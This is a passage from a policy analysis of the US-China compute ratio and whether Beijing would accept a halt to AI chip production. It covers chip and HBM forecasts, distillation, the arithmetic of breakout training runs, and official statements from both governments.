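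These low yields are also the best reason to expect rapid growth. If CXMT reached SK Hynix's yield, it would get 2 to 3.5 times as much usable memory from the same wafers. CXMT is also adding wafers, and Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis estimates in which its HBM lines grow from 30,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. In Epoch AI's median estimate, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks over those two years from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply to 11 times. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from about 3 times to 9 times over the same period, which offsets most of Huawei's gain.

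Huawei's roadmap would not offset this. At its September 2026 conference, the company moved the Ascend 960DT up from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, with the 970 to follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Each generation is meant to have roughly double the computing power of the last. The chairman who announced this did not explain how Huawei would get past its manufacturing bottlenecks, according to the Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Epoch AI expects the doublings to come mostly from packing more silicon into each chip, which lowers yields, and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance until at least 2030.

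Washington could also slow SMIC's expansion. The Match Act, a bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to align their limits on chipmaking equipment with American ones, has gone into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*. It could restrict the DUV machines that SMIC needs to expand. Forecasts of the gap without a halt therefore depend partly on American export policy.

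### The optimistic forecasts

Some analysts expect far more from China. UBS estimates that domestic companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of the domestic AI server market as early as 2026. Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand* reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Chinese supply could exceed domestic demand by 2028.

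All three forecasts compare Chinese supply with the Chinese market, so the gap with the United States could widen even if they are right. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones at the end of 2025, by CFR's account, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. If chips take the same share of both budgets and China buys only domestic ones, it would add roughly 4 per cent as much compute as the United States. To reach the 10 per cent that it needs, its companies would have to spend about a third as much as American ones. They might do that if they could buy more chips, since CFR thinks scarcity is the main reason they spend so little.

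Bernstein's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Huawei's account of the market. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told journalists in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even inside China, according to a transcript published by Vietnam Investment Review as *Huawei designs computing system linking one million artificial intelligence processors* (2026).

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is the most optimistic about China's progress in memory. It places China one generation behind in HBM and expects a natural window for catching up in 2028. The one-generation estimate may be right for the samples CXMT sends out, but it is misleading for volume production because most of what CXMT makes is unusable.

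The unit of measurement also matters. Counting memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM will rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. That trend favours China, but 3.2 per cent is still well below break-even.

The strongest case that China would gain ground without a halt comes from a rough Epoch AI calculation for 2030. It estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year if Chinese memory makers reach 2 million wafers a month and devote 30 per cent of them to HBM. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei will not catch up, because Nvidia's output would be about seven times larger even if it had stopped growing in 2028. But a halt would freeze the ratio at 10 to 1, so continued production at 7 to 1 would shift it in China's favour.

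Estimating when a halt would begin to hurt China's relative position requires some interpolation. Suppose Nvidia makes 48 million H100 equivalents in 2027 and 100 million in each of the next three years, while Huawei, using Chinese HBM, makes 0.3 million in 2027, 1 million in 2028, 4 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030. Over the four years, Nvidia would add about 350 million and Huawei about 20 million, a ratio of 17 to 1, so a halt from 2027 to 2030 would still have protected China's position. If Huawei's output doubled again in 2031 while Nvidia's stayed flat, the cumulative ratio would fall to about 9 to 1. On these figures, which favor China in their assumptions about US output, a halt beginning in 2027 would, from about its fifth year, leave China with less compute relative to the US than it would have had without a halt.

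### Five years of growth, as an illustration

A simple, illustrative calculation shows how sensitive that date is to growth rates. The United States starts with 10 units of compute and China with 1. In the first year the United States adds 10 units, which is roughly what we would expect if Nvidia's output in 2026 exceeded all the compute sold from 2022 to 2025. China adds 0.4 units, or 4 per cent as much, and then doubles its additions every year, while American additions stay at 10. The table gives the resulting ratio at the end of each year, with other growth rates below.

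| Growth in yearly additions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US constant, China doubles | 14.3 | 13.6 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| US constant, China triples | 14.3 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| US grows by half, China doubles | 14.3 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| US doubles, China triples | 14.3 | 15.4 | 12.9 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Both double | 14.3 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 22.9 | 23.9 |

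In the top row, a halt of up to three years leaves China with a better ratio than it would otherwise have had, and a longer halt leaves it with a worse one. By the third year China is adding 1.6 units to America's 10, a much better rate than 1 to 10, but it has not yet made up for its shortfall in the first year. If American additions grow by half each year, the crossover moves to the sixth year. If both countries' additions double each year, there is no crossover, and the ratio gradually approaches 25 to 1.

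Epoch AI's figures are closest to the row in which American additions double and China's triple. Nvidia's output slightly more than doubles each year from 2026 to 2028, and Huawei's output on Chinese HBM nearly triples. But China's starting point is lower, because Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM come to only about half a per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026. If China began with 0.05 units instead of 0.4, the ratio after five years would be about 45 to 1 even with the tripling. China's ability to keep obtaining smuggled HBM, or to keep finding uses for chips without HBM, could therefore matter more to the result than its growth rate over the next few years.

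An American slowdown would help China more than most plausible improvements at CXMT. The scenario in the constant row could happen if investors lost patience with unprofitable data centres or if power ran short. A Chinese planner who expects an American bust has more reason to refuse a halt than one who trusts Epoch AI's forecast.

### Wear during a halt

During a halt owners could not replace worn-out chips, and China's stock might shrink faster than America's. CFR describes Huawei's Ascends as substantially less reliable than Nvidia's chips but gives no failure rate. If, for illustration, 10 per cent of China's remaining chips and 5 per cent of America's failed each year, China would have 59 per cent of its stock left after five years and the United States 77 per cent. A ratio of 10 to 1 would become about 13 to 1. This overstates the change, because much of China's stock consists of Nvidia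 chips, which should last as long as those in the United States. If only half of China's stock failed at the higher rate, the ratio would be a little over 11 to 1.

During a halt, the age of each country's chips could matter more than their brand. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output, over half of the world's compute will be less than a year old at the end of 2026. China's stock has grown more slowly, so it is older on average. If chips tend to fail after a certain number of years, China would lose a larger part of its stock early in the halt. China could ask for the right to make replacements, but it would make them on the production lines that a halt is supposed to close.

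### What idle factories would cost China

Considering only each country's stock of AI chips, the forecasts mostly suggest that China would be better off over a few years with a halt than without one. But the effect on China's chip industry is a reason for China to prefer continued production.

In the illustration where American additions stay constant and China's double, a three-year halt keeps the ratio at 10 to 1 when it would otherwise have been 10.5 to 1, which leaves China slightly better off. But if production then resumes where it left off, the ratio in year five is 13.6 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 without the halt, because the halt has delayed China's catch-up by three years. If both countries' additions would have doubled, the same delay leaves China better off in year five, at 18.2 to 1 instead of 23.9 to 1. A government that is confident in its own chip industry will therefore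 see a halt as a much greater sacrifice than one that isn't, even if their forecasts for the next three years are the same.

A halt would cost Chinese companies a modest amount of revenue for now. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. American companies would lose about twenty times as much, since 5.9 million Nvidia chips would bring in some $236 billion at roughly $40,000 each, Epoch AI's price for a B300. CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* notes that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Nearly all of that profit must therefore come from ordinary memory, which a halt on accelerators would not cover. China's larger loss would come later, as Morgan Stanley thinks the Chinese market for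 AI chips could reach 646 billion yuan (about $96 billion) by 2030.

China has also been spending heavily to prepare for that market. SMIC is expanding, Huawei is adding two fabs of its own, and CXMT is building fabs in Shanghai and Hefei. Huawei also plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking layers of processor, which it calls LogicFolding. For this it can build on Chinese assembly firms such as JCET, which have packaged other countries' chips for decades. Self-reliance in technology is central to the current Five-Year Plan. Xu defends domestic chips mainly on grounds of security, saying they may be less advanced but "at least their supply is assured". A halt would take that assurance away just as China was beginning to get it, and leave the country dependent on an ageing stock of chips, a large part of it American.

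How much know-how China would lose depends on how much the halt covers. Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in several generations of phone processors, which would presumably stay legal, before bringing it to its Ascend AI chips in 2030. SMIC could keep making those phone processors on its most advanced lines and go on reducing defects. CXMT would be worse off, because HBM has little use outside AI accelerators and its engineers would have to stop while most of their output was still failing. SK Hynix and Samsung would also have to stop, but they could return to a mature process. If the halt also restricted research on chip manufacturing, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would, even the work on phone processors might be restricted.

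China would therefore want the right to keep building and improving its chip factories during a halt. Scher and colleagues explain why the US would resist. They regard chip sales as a short-lived risk because chips wear out, whereas a factory can make new ones for many years. They are especially worried that a country could join the agreement, build up its own supply chain and then leave.

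## Models of what a frozen ratio is worth

Analysts usually convert a compute ratio into the number of months by which the side with fewer chips trails, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. Those months are a poor measure of what a production halt would lock in, because they are based on a period when both countries' compute was growing fast.

### From a compute ratio to months of lead

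IFP starts from its 16 to 1 ratio between the leading American and Chinese laboratories and estimates that such a ratio has historically been worth a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk, which used the model in December 2026 to analyse how a slowdown by American companies would affect Chinese AI. IFP then estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models.

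A ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so a lead of 13 months works out to a little over three months per doubling. At that rate, a ratio of 10 to 1 would be worth about 11 months and a ratio of 20 to 1 about 14. The ratio can range from 8 to 1 to 20 to 1, depending on whose chips are counted, but this changes the lead by only about four months.

If compute quadruples every year, as Gan assumes, and better training methods triple what developers can do with the same chips each year, the effective compute behind the best models grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level in a little over 13 months, which matches IFP's figure almost exactly.

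Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years, while IFP's rate would give 11 months. Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington cuts off China's access to American chips and stops it from distilling American models, though Anthropic would benefit commercially from a crackdown on distillation. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China stays only three to six months behind through 2028, partly because it steals American algorithms and finished models.

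The measured lag is shorter than most of these. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the best US models by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for IFP, puts the lag at around eight months. DeepSeek has said that its V4 model trails the best models by three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

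IFP estimates that compute alone would give the US a 13-month lead and that distillation recovers 6.5 months of it. The remaining 6.5 months is close to Epoch AI's average lag, but the match is weak support for the model. Epoch AI dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. If the true lag is nine months, compute alone might produce a lead of more than 15 months, or distillation might recover less than IFP thinks. The lag has varied between four and 14 months, which is too much variation to tell which explanation is right.

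### What Chinese companies gain by copying

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can target particular skills by choosing the questions (CNAS, 2026). According to Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. A company that distils can gain many of the resulting skills without running all the failed attempts. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples generated by its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

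IFP's estimate is equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, as 80,000 Hours puts it, because 6.5 months is two doublings at IFP's rate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also estimates severalfold savings, though probably less than tenfold, based on several kinds of evidence. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's effect in that case.

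Distillation works less well when the model being trained is smaller. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a competition mathematics test. Distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses for each token) scored 72.6 and 28.9 per cent. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the IFP report, told Hindustan Times that the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation. His estimate agrees with IFP's model but is hardly independent of it.

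Chinese companies benefit in other ways from being behind. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A laboratory that waits a few months can buy the same specialised training data for much less, and can adopt methods that American companies have already tested. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They argue that the present lag is weak evidence of what the lag would be if American development slowed, because the progress China derives from the United States would slow too.

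American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills better than others. When a model writes software, its edits and test runs usually remain visible to the customer, so a Chinese company can train on them. Tom's Hardware reports that the crackdown could widen China's lag to nine months.

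A production halt would not stop distillation, and neither would most caps on training. Epoch AI says a developer can distil R1 with around 4 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 32 billion active parameters on those tokens would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft starts requiring approval. Chinese companies could therefore keep copying whatever models American companies went on selling.

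But copying only brings a follower up to the leader. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese report that he thought distillation could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leader. If a halt came with a pause in development, China would have no new American models to copy and could at most catch up with the last ones released.

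### Why the months stretch when compute stops growing

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two meanings of a lag in months. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Published lags are nearly always backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

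While both sides grow at the same steady rate, the two gaps are equal, because the follower advances as fast as the leader did. During that growth, China can reach today's American level largely by waiting for more chips. Under a halt, no more chips arrive, so only better methods can make up for the ones it lacks. If methods improve threefold each year, a 16-fold shortage takes about 2.5 years to make up (3 × 3 × √3 is about 16). If they improve sixfold, it takes about 1.5 years. The table gives results for other ratios in months, next to the lead that IFP's rate implies while compute is growing.

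| Compute ratio | Lead while compute grows | Catch-up under a halt, methods improve 3-fold a year | Catch-up under a halt, methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 8 | 18 | 11 |
| 10 to 1 | 11 | 25 | 15 |
| 16 to 1 | 13 | 30 | 19 |
| 20 to 1 | 14 | 33 | 20 |

The last two columns assume that the leader stands still. If American methods improve as fast as Chinese ones, China reaches the old American level after 2.5 years, by which time the United States has made another 2.5 years of progress. The American lead would then have grown from 13 months to 30 because both sides were progressing more slowly, even though the compute ratio and the relative quality of their methods had not changed. The lead in months would therefore be a poor measure of how much the halt had harmed China.

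The threefold rate has reasonable support. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text-prediction tests. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement per year. Their confidence interval is five to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year. Making up a 16-fold shortage takes four halvings, which would take 32 months at their central estimate and 20 to 56 months across their interval. The sixfold rate is slightly faster than the fastest rate in that interval and is best read as a guess about what happens if AI systems speed up the research.

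These rates may not hold during a halt. According to Epoch AI, laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, partly because they have to test whether new methods still work at a larger scale. With a fixed supply of chips, experiments would compete with paying customers for compute, and progress might slow. Some methods, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, also save more compute in larger training runs, which would help the side with more chips.

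China may not need to discover the better methods itself. Ideas spread through publications and researchers who change employers, although Epoch AI points out that they spread in both directions and that American companies also study Chinese papers. If distillation is worth a fourfold increase in chips, a ratio of 16 to 1 acts like 4 to 1, and China would need about 15 months at the threefold rate to match a leader who stood still. That is half the time in the table, but distillation requires American companies to keep selling access to their best models.

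### Training, running models and breakout

How much the ratio matters also depends on what each side may do with its chips. The conversions into months apply in full only if the halt comes without a cap on training. A cap as low as the one in the MIRI draft would remove most of the training advantage of having more chips, but the side with more chips could still do more permitted runs at once, and so more experiments, which could lead to better methods.

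The ratio matters more for running finished models. The number of copies of a model a country can run is proportional to its number of chips, provided the chips have enough memory. With a 10 to 1 lead in chips, the United States could run roughly a million copies of a model that did office work or wrote software if China could run 100,000. Chinese developers can offset some of this lead by making models that need less computing power to run. DeepSeek has been good at that, but it publishes its methods, so American companies can adopt them.

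Those copies could also do AI research. Epoch AI warns that companies with more compute can use more of the best models to speed up their own work, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stayed fixed. In April 2026, it thought the gains were noticeable but not yet game-changing. Fist and colleagues note that a shortage of compute for experiments and diminishing returns to research effort could limit these gains. A halt would worsen the compute shortage on both sides. Still, a Chinese government that expected AI systems to take over most AI research would have good reason to think that the capability gap could widen even with a frozen chip ratio.

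Some ways of slowing development would make the number of copies more important. If governments decided that automated AI research was too risky, Fist and colleagues propose giving companies incentives to shift compute from it to running models for customers, or to making the research safer. This might satisfy people who worry about runaway development, but it would move compute into running models, where a tenfold advantage in chips is worth the most.

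In a breakout, the size of the stock determines how quickly a country can complete a forbidden training run. The time is the number of operations divided by the speed the chips actually achieve:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

A run of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times the cap in the MIRI draft and about 250 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute DeepSeek used for R1. A million chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second would together do 4 × 10^20 a second at 40 per cent utilisation, and would finish the run in about 29 days. A hundred thousand such chips would need about 290 days.

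The difference gives the United States a margin of about 260 days. If China broke out with 100,000 chips and American inspectors noticed at once, the United States could wait more than eight months before starting the same run and still finish first. An American breakout would take less than a month, and Beijing might not realize what was happening before it ended. China would therefore have more to fear from cheating by the other side than the United States would, even under the same limits.

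Both countries have more than 100,000 chips. The roughly 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China could finish the run in about 16 days if they were all connected, but a single training run needs very fast links between chips, and China's chips are spread across many smaller clusters. The size of the largest clusters therefore matters more for breakout than the national total. China also couldn't count on the chips it rents in Malaysia, since the operators could cut off access once a breakout became known.

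A long halt would shrink the American margin if research on training methods continued. After 2.5 years of threefold improvement a year, developers would need only a sixteenth as many operations to train a model of the same quality. The run would take about 18 days on 100,000 chips and less than two days on a million. The ratio would still be 10 to 1, but the American margin would have fallen from 260 days to 16. Breakout would be easier for both countries, and neither would have much time to respond to the other's. Washington could reasonably become more nervous about the agreement over time, even though its share of the world's chips had not changed.

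### If only the United States stopped

Some of the same models bear on whether the United States needs China to sign an agreement. ChinaTalk examines pacing, which means deliberately slowing development of the most capable AI systems, and concludes that restricting American companies' compute would erase a chunk of the US lead but probably not all of it. At IFP's rate, laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose a little over three months. If they instead delayed releasing finished models by an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months less of new material to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

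In an online exchange in early 2026, people argued over a proposal that some of them feared would slow only the United States, just after it had given China a reason to pursue AI much more aggressively. One participant thought, without being sure, that the United States already had enough data centres to stay ahead of China for quite a while if it alone stopped buying new chips. Another cited a fivefold American advantage in mid-2025 and expected it to have grown since. The first participant also guessed that even a worldwide stop to chip production would multiply the time to vastly superhuman AI by only 1.3 to 3.

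Nobody in the exchange calculated how long the American lead would last, but the earlier illustration of five years of growth gives a rough answer if the United States adds nothing to its 10 units of compute. China starts with 1 unit. If its additions double every year, it has 7 units after four years and passes the United States during the fifth. If they triple every year, it passes the United States during the fourth. If China has to rely on its own memory chips, and its additions start at only 0.05 units, it doesn't pass the United States until the sixth year, even with tripling.

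So the participant who expected the United States to stay ahead for a while was probably right about compute, if "a while" means three to five years. But the estimate counts only the chips China makes itself. If American companies stopped buying chips but TSMC kept producing them, Nvidia would look for customers elsewhere, and some of the chips would presumably reach Chinese companies through smugglers or foreign data centres. A unilateral halt at the factories, which the United States might be able to impose through its allies, would prevent most of this.

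The American debate usually treats a lead as the amount by which the country can slow down without falling behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None had a clear answer, and she took the implicit one to be "the larger, the better".

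## Public statements and conduct: what Beijing and Washington have shown they would accept

No Chinese official or prominent scholar seems to have commented publicly on a halt to AI chip production, so the evidence of how Beijing would respond is indirect. It comes from Chinese statements on related subjects, mainly American export controls and American calls to slow AI down, and from what the Chinese government does about chips. Washington's position is easier to establish because senior Americans have said publicly whether they would slow down and how large a lead they want.

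### The nearest Chinese responses

In May 2026 China's Foreign Ministry criticized the Match Act, an American bill on chipmaking equipment that would limit what China can make. The ministry called the bill further evidence that Washington overstretches the concept of national security, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. This is the official statement closest to the subject of production, but it is weak evidence of how the ministry would respond to a production halt. The bill would hold back Chinese fabs while Taiwanese and South Korean ones carried on, whereas a halt would apply to all of them.

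Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai have discussed a pause in AI development, though not in chip production. In June 2026 Anthropic called on the leading laboratories to slow or pause training of their most advanced models, provided that others did the same and everybody could verify it. Two weeks later, the scholars' *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) concluded that the conditions for such a pause do not exist. The scholars noted that Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing three days before its appeal. They also repeated an industry analyst's question about whether the company wanted to freeze the competitive landscape to protect its position, which is the lock-in objection applied to companies instead of countries.

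The Fudan scholars also object that a pause would be hard to verify. They argue that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, because a laboratory can train a model covertly in a private data centre, and that thousands of start-ups and academic groups would fall outside any agreement. These objections have much less force against a production halt, because fabs are large, few and hard to hide, and start-ups don't run them. By the scholars' reasoning, a production halt might be easier to verify than the pause Anthropic wanted, but it would also give more reason to worry about a frozen landscape, because it would directly fix the ratio of chips between the two countries.

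### What Chinese leaders say

In his 2026 remarks on AI, Xi Jinping both raised safety concerns and criticised American restrictions. In a speech in Shanghai in July he said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He also criticised American curbs on sharing technology and said that closer partnerships could help prevent "historical injustice in AI", according to PBS. At the White House in September he said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other (Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*). When he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he again raised human control and called for closer coordination on safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts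 to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

None of this is a position on limiting compute. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's comment after the September summit bears most closely on the lock-in. At the summit, both governments endorsed a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Wang then told reporters that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". The Los Angeles Times published his definition in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a paid supplement from the state newspaper China Daily. A treaty that left the United States with ten times China's chips would be hard to reconcile with that definition. But so are the present export controls, and China still trades and negotiates with Washington. Wang's definition shows how Chinese diplomats would argue against a halt in the first round of talks, but not whether they would prefer the status quo.

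On 14 September, Reuters asked China's Foreign Ministry about Amodei's call for American companies to pace their development. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper the governance of AI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to the framing and not taking a position on any pacing mechanism. Amodei's essay combined pacing with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, so the ministry could object to the package without saying whether it would accept the slowdown by itself.

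### What companies ask for and what state media say

Chinese companies and policy experts have been more specific about what they want. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. The most frequent request was that Washington take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists. The second was access to TSMC, which the Chinese side considered more achievable than access to EUV machines. Access to TSMC would matter most during the roughly five years they expected China to need to develop a usable EUV machine of its own. Several people from AI laboratories also argued that if Washington cared about safety, it would let them have more compute, because laboratories short of compute cut corners on testing.

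These are requests for more chips, from people whose businesses would benefit. A production halt would meet none of them, and it would make access to TSMC nearly worthless for AI, since TSMC could no longer make accelerators for anybody. But the same people were willing to talk about safety, and several volunteered support for an international standard for evaluating AI systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their requests also suggest concessions that Washington could offer Chinese companies in a trade. Removal from a sanctions list, for example, would still be valuable during a halt.

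State media have reacted to the American debate with open suspicion. In September the party-owned newspaper Global Times published the views of Chinese analysts, who thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to were trying to contain China's AI and preserve American technological dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead naturally wants everybody else to slow down. He did not expect any American company to slow down itself. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

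The article is good evidence of how a Chinese government would justify rejecting a halt, but weaker evidence that the government believes that justification. The newspaper chose the speakers, whose fields are telecoms and trade, and asked them about an American essay that openly sought to preserve the American lead. Ma's prediction that American companies would keep running could not apply to a halt that inspectors enforced at TSMC. His point about leaders could still apply, because it requires only that the side in front gains from a halt.

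A post from the state broadcaster CCTV around the start of September is more useful because observers widely took it as a signal of Beijing's terms for the coming AI talks. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, the post set two conditions, that the two sides distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition and that the United States first prove that any rules bind its own companies.

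A production halt would easily meet the second condition, since American companies would lose far more revenue than Chinese ones. The first condition would be harder to meet because a halt would stop chips for recommendation systems and hospital software as well as chips for training dangerous models, so Chinese officials could describe it as a disguised attempt to compete. They would find it harder to say that about a cap on the largest training runs.

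### The H200 episode

Beijing's conduct over Nvidia's H200 is the best evidence of what it is willing to give up to build a domestic chip industry. In November 2025 it barred foreign AI chips from data centres with state funding. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, saw the ban as a sign of both confidence and constraint. On 8 December the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever cleared for China (CFR). By January Chinese buyers had reportedly suspended their orders (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What China's Nvidia Chip Pause Signals About the Future of AI*).

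Nvidia restarted production of the H200 in March after new Chinese orders, and Tencent indicated that it would buy. But by the end of April Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (cited in Trivium China, 2026). Beijing later let a few technology companies buy capped quantities. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for surplus H200s in the first half of the year (The Korea Times). In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that it had stopped shipping the chips to China (Global Times, *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*).

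By CFR's figures, H200s bought in large numbers were the only legal import that could have narrowed the gap in 2026. A government that cared above all about the compute ratio would have accepted as many as it could get. Trivium China, a research firm, called Beijing's refusal a huge mistake that protected Chinese chipmakers at the direct expense of Chinese AI companies, whose growth was held back by a shortage of compute.

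In this episode Beijing knowingly tolerated a wider gap, so the size of the gap alone would probably not make it refuse a production halt. But it tolerated the gap to give Chinese factories customers and experience, and a halt would stop those factories.

Other explanations would weaken both inferences. Global Times blamed Nvidia's terms, which required payment in advance without refunds even though American policy might change at any moment. Chinese companies also had access to better chips than the H200. Graylin and colleagues report that they still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, through partners abroad. While that route was open, refusing the H200 did them relatively little harm. The November rule on remote access has made the route much riskier, so Beijing's next decision on the H200 would have been a clearer test, but Nvidia has stopped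 shipping it. On 23 November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China was in talks to buy the chips that Trump was still willing to sell, and Guo replied only that China had already made its position on export controls clear.

### The silence about chip controls in September

After the Washington summit, the Chinese government listed eight results, published in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They include a tariff cut, a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but nothing on export controls. In Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials had tied progress on AI safety to the removal of those controls, according to former members of the Biden administration.

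Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, found the omission "especially strange" because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. He attributes the change to growing confidence in China's own chips. The 2022 controls may have surprised Beijing, he said, but China has since made real progress on a domestic supply chain.

If Chan is right, Beijing finds the present gap easier to accept than it did in 2024, but a production halt has become less attractive, because a government that trusts its own fabs has the most to lose from one. That trust may be misplaced, since Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips.

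The silence could also have simpler causes. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that his side had excluded all national-security controls from the trade talks, so Chinese negotiators may have left out a demand they knew would fail. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant who also contributed to the Shanghai report, thinks that neither government can admit to progress on chips because each has a strong domestic faction that would call it a concession. He suspects that Beijing privately asked for assurances against new controls.

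Events in November fit Triolo's account better than an explanation based on confidence alone. On 17 November, the day after the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access, Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and urged Washington to return to consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Two days later Xi met Trump, and the official Chinese account of the meeting again did not mention chips. Chinese ministries had just complained loudly about the controls, so the omission cannot mean that Beijing has stopped objecting to them.

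Beijing's silence on export controls shows that it no longer makes their removal a condition for talking about AI safety. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue took place in September as part of the trade consultations. Those consultations would have been a natural place to raise chips, but Greer, who attended, said that nobody brought up export controls in the AI talks. However, the talks concern incidents and testing, which would not require either side to give up compute. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

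### What Washington has ruled out

American officials have not said that the United States would gladly sign a halt, as the lock-in objection assumes. On 8 September, Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." House Speaker Mike Johnson said a week later that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and said its lead was a year or more (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

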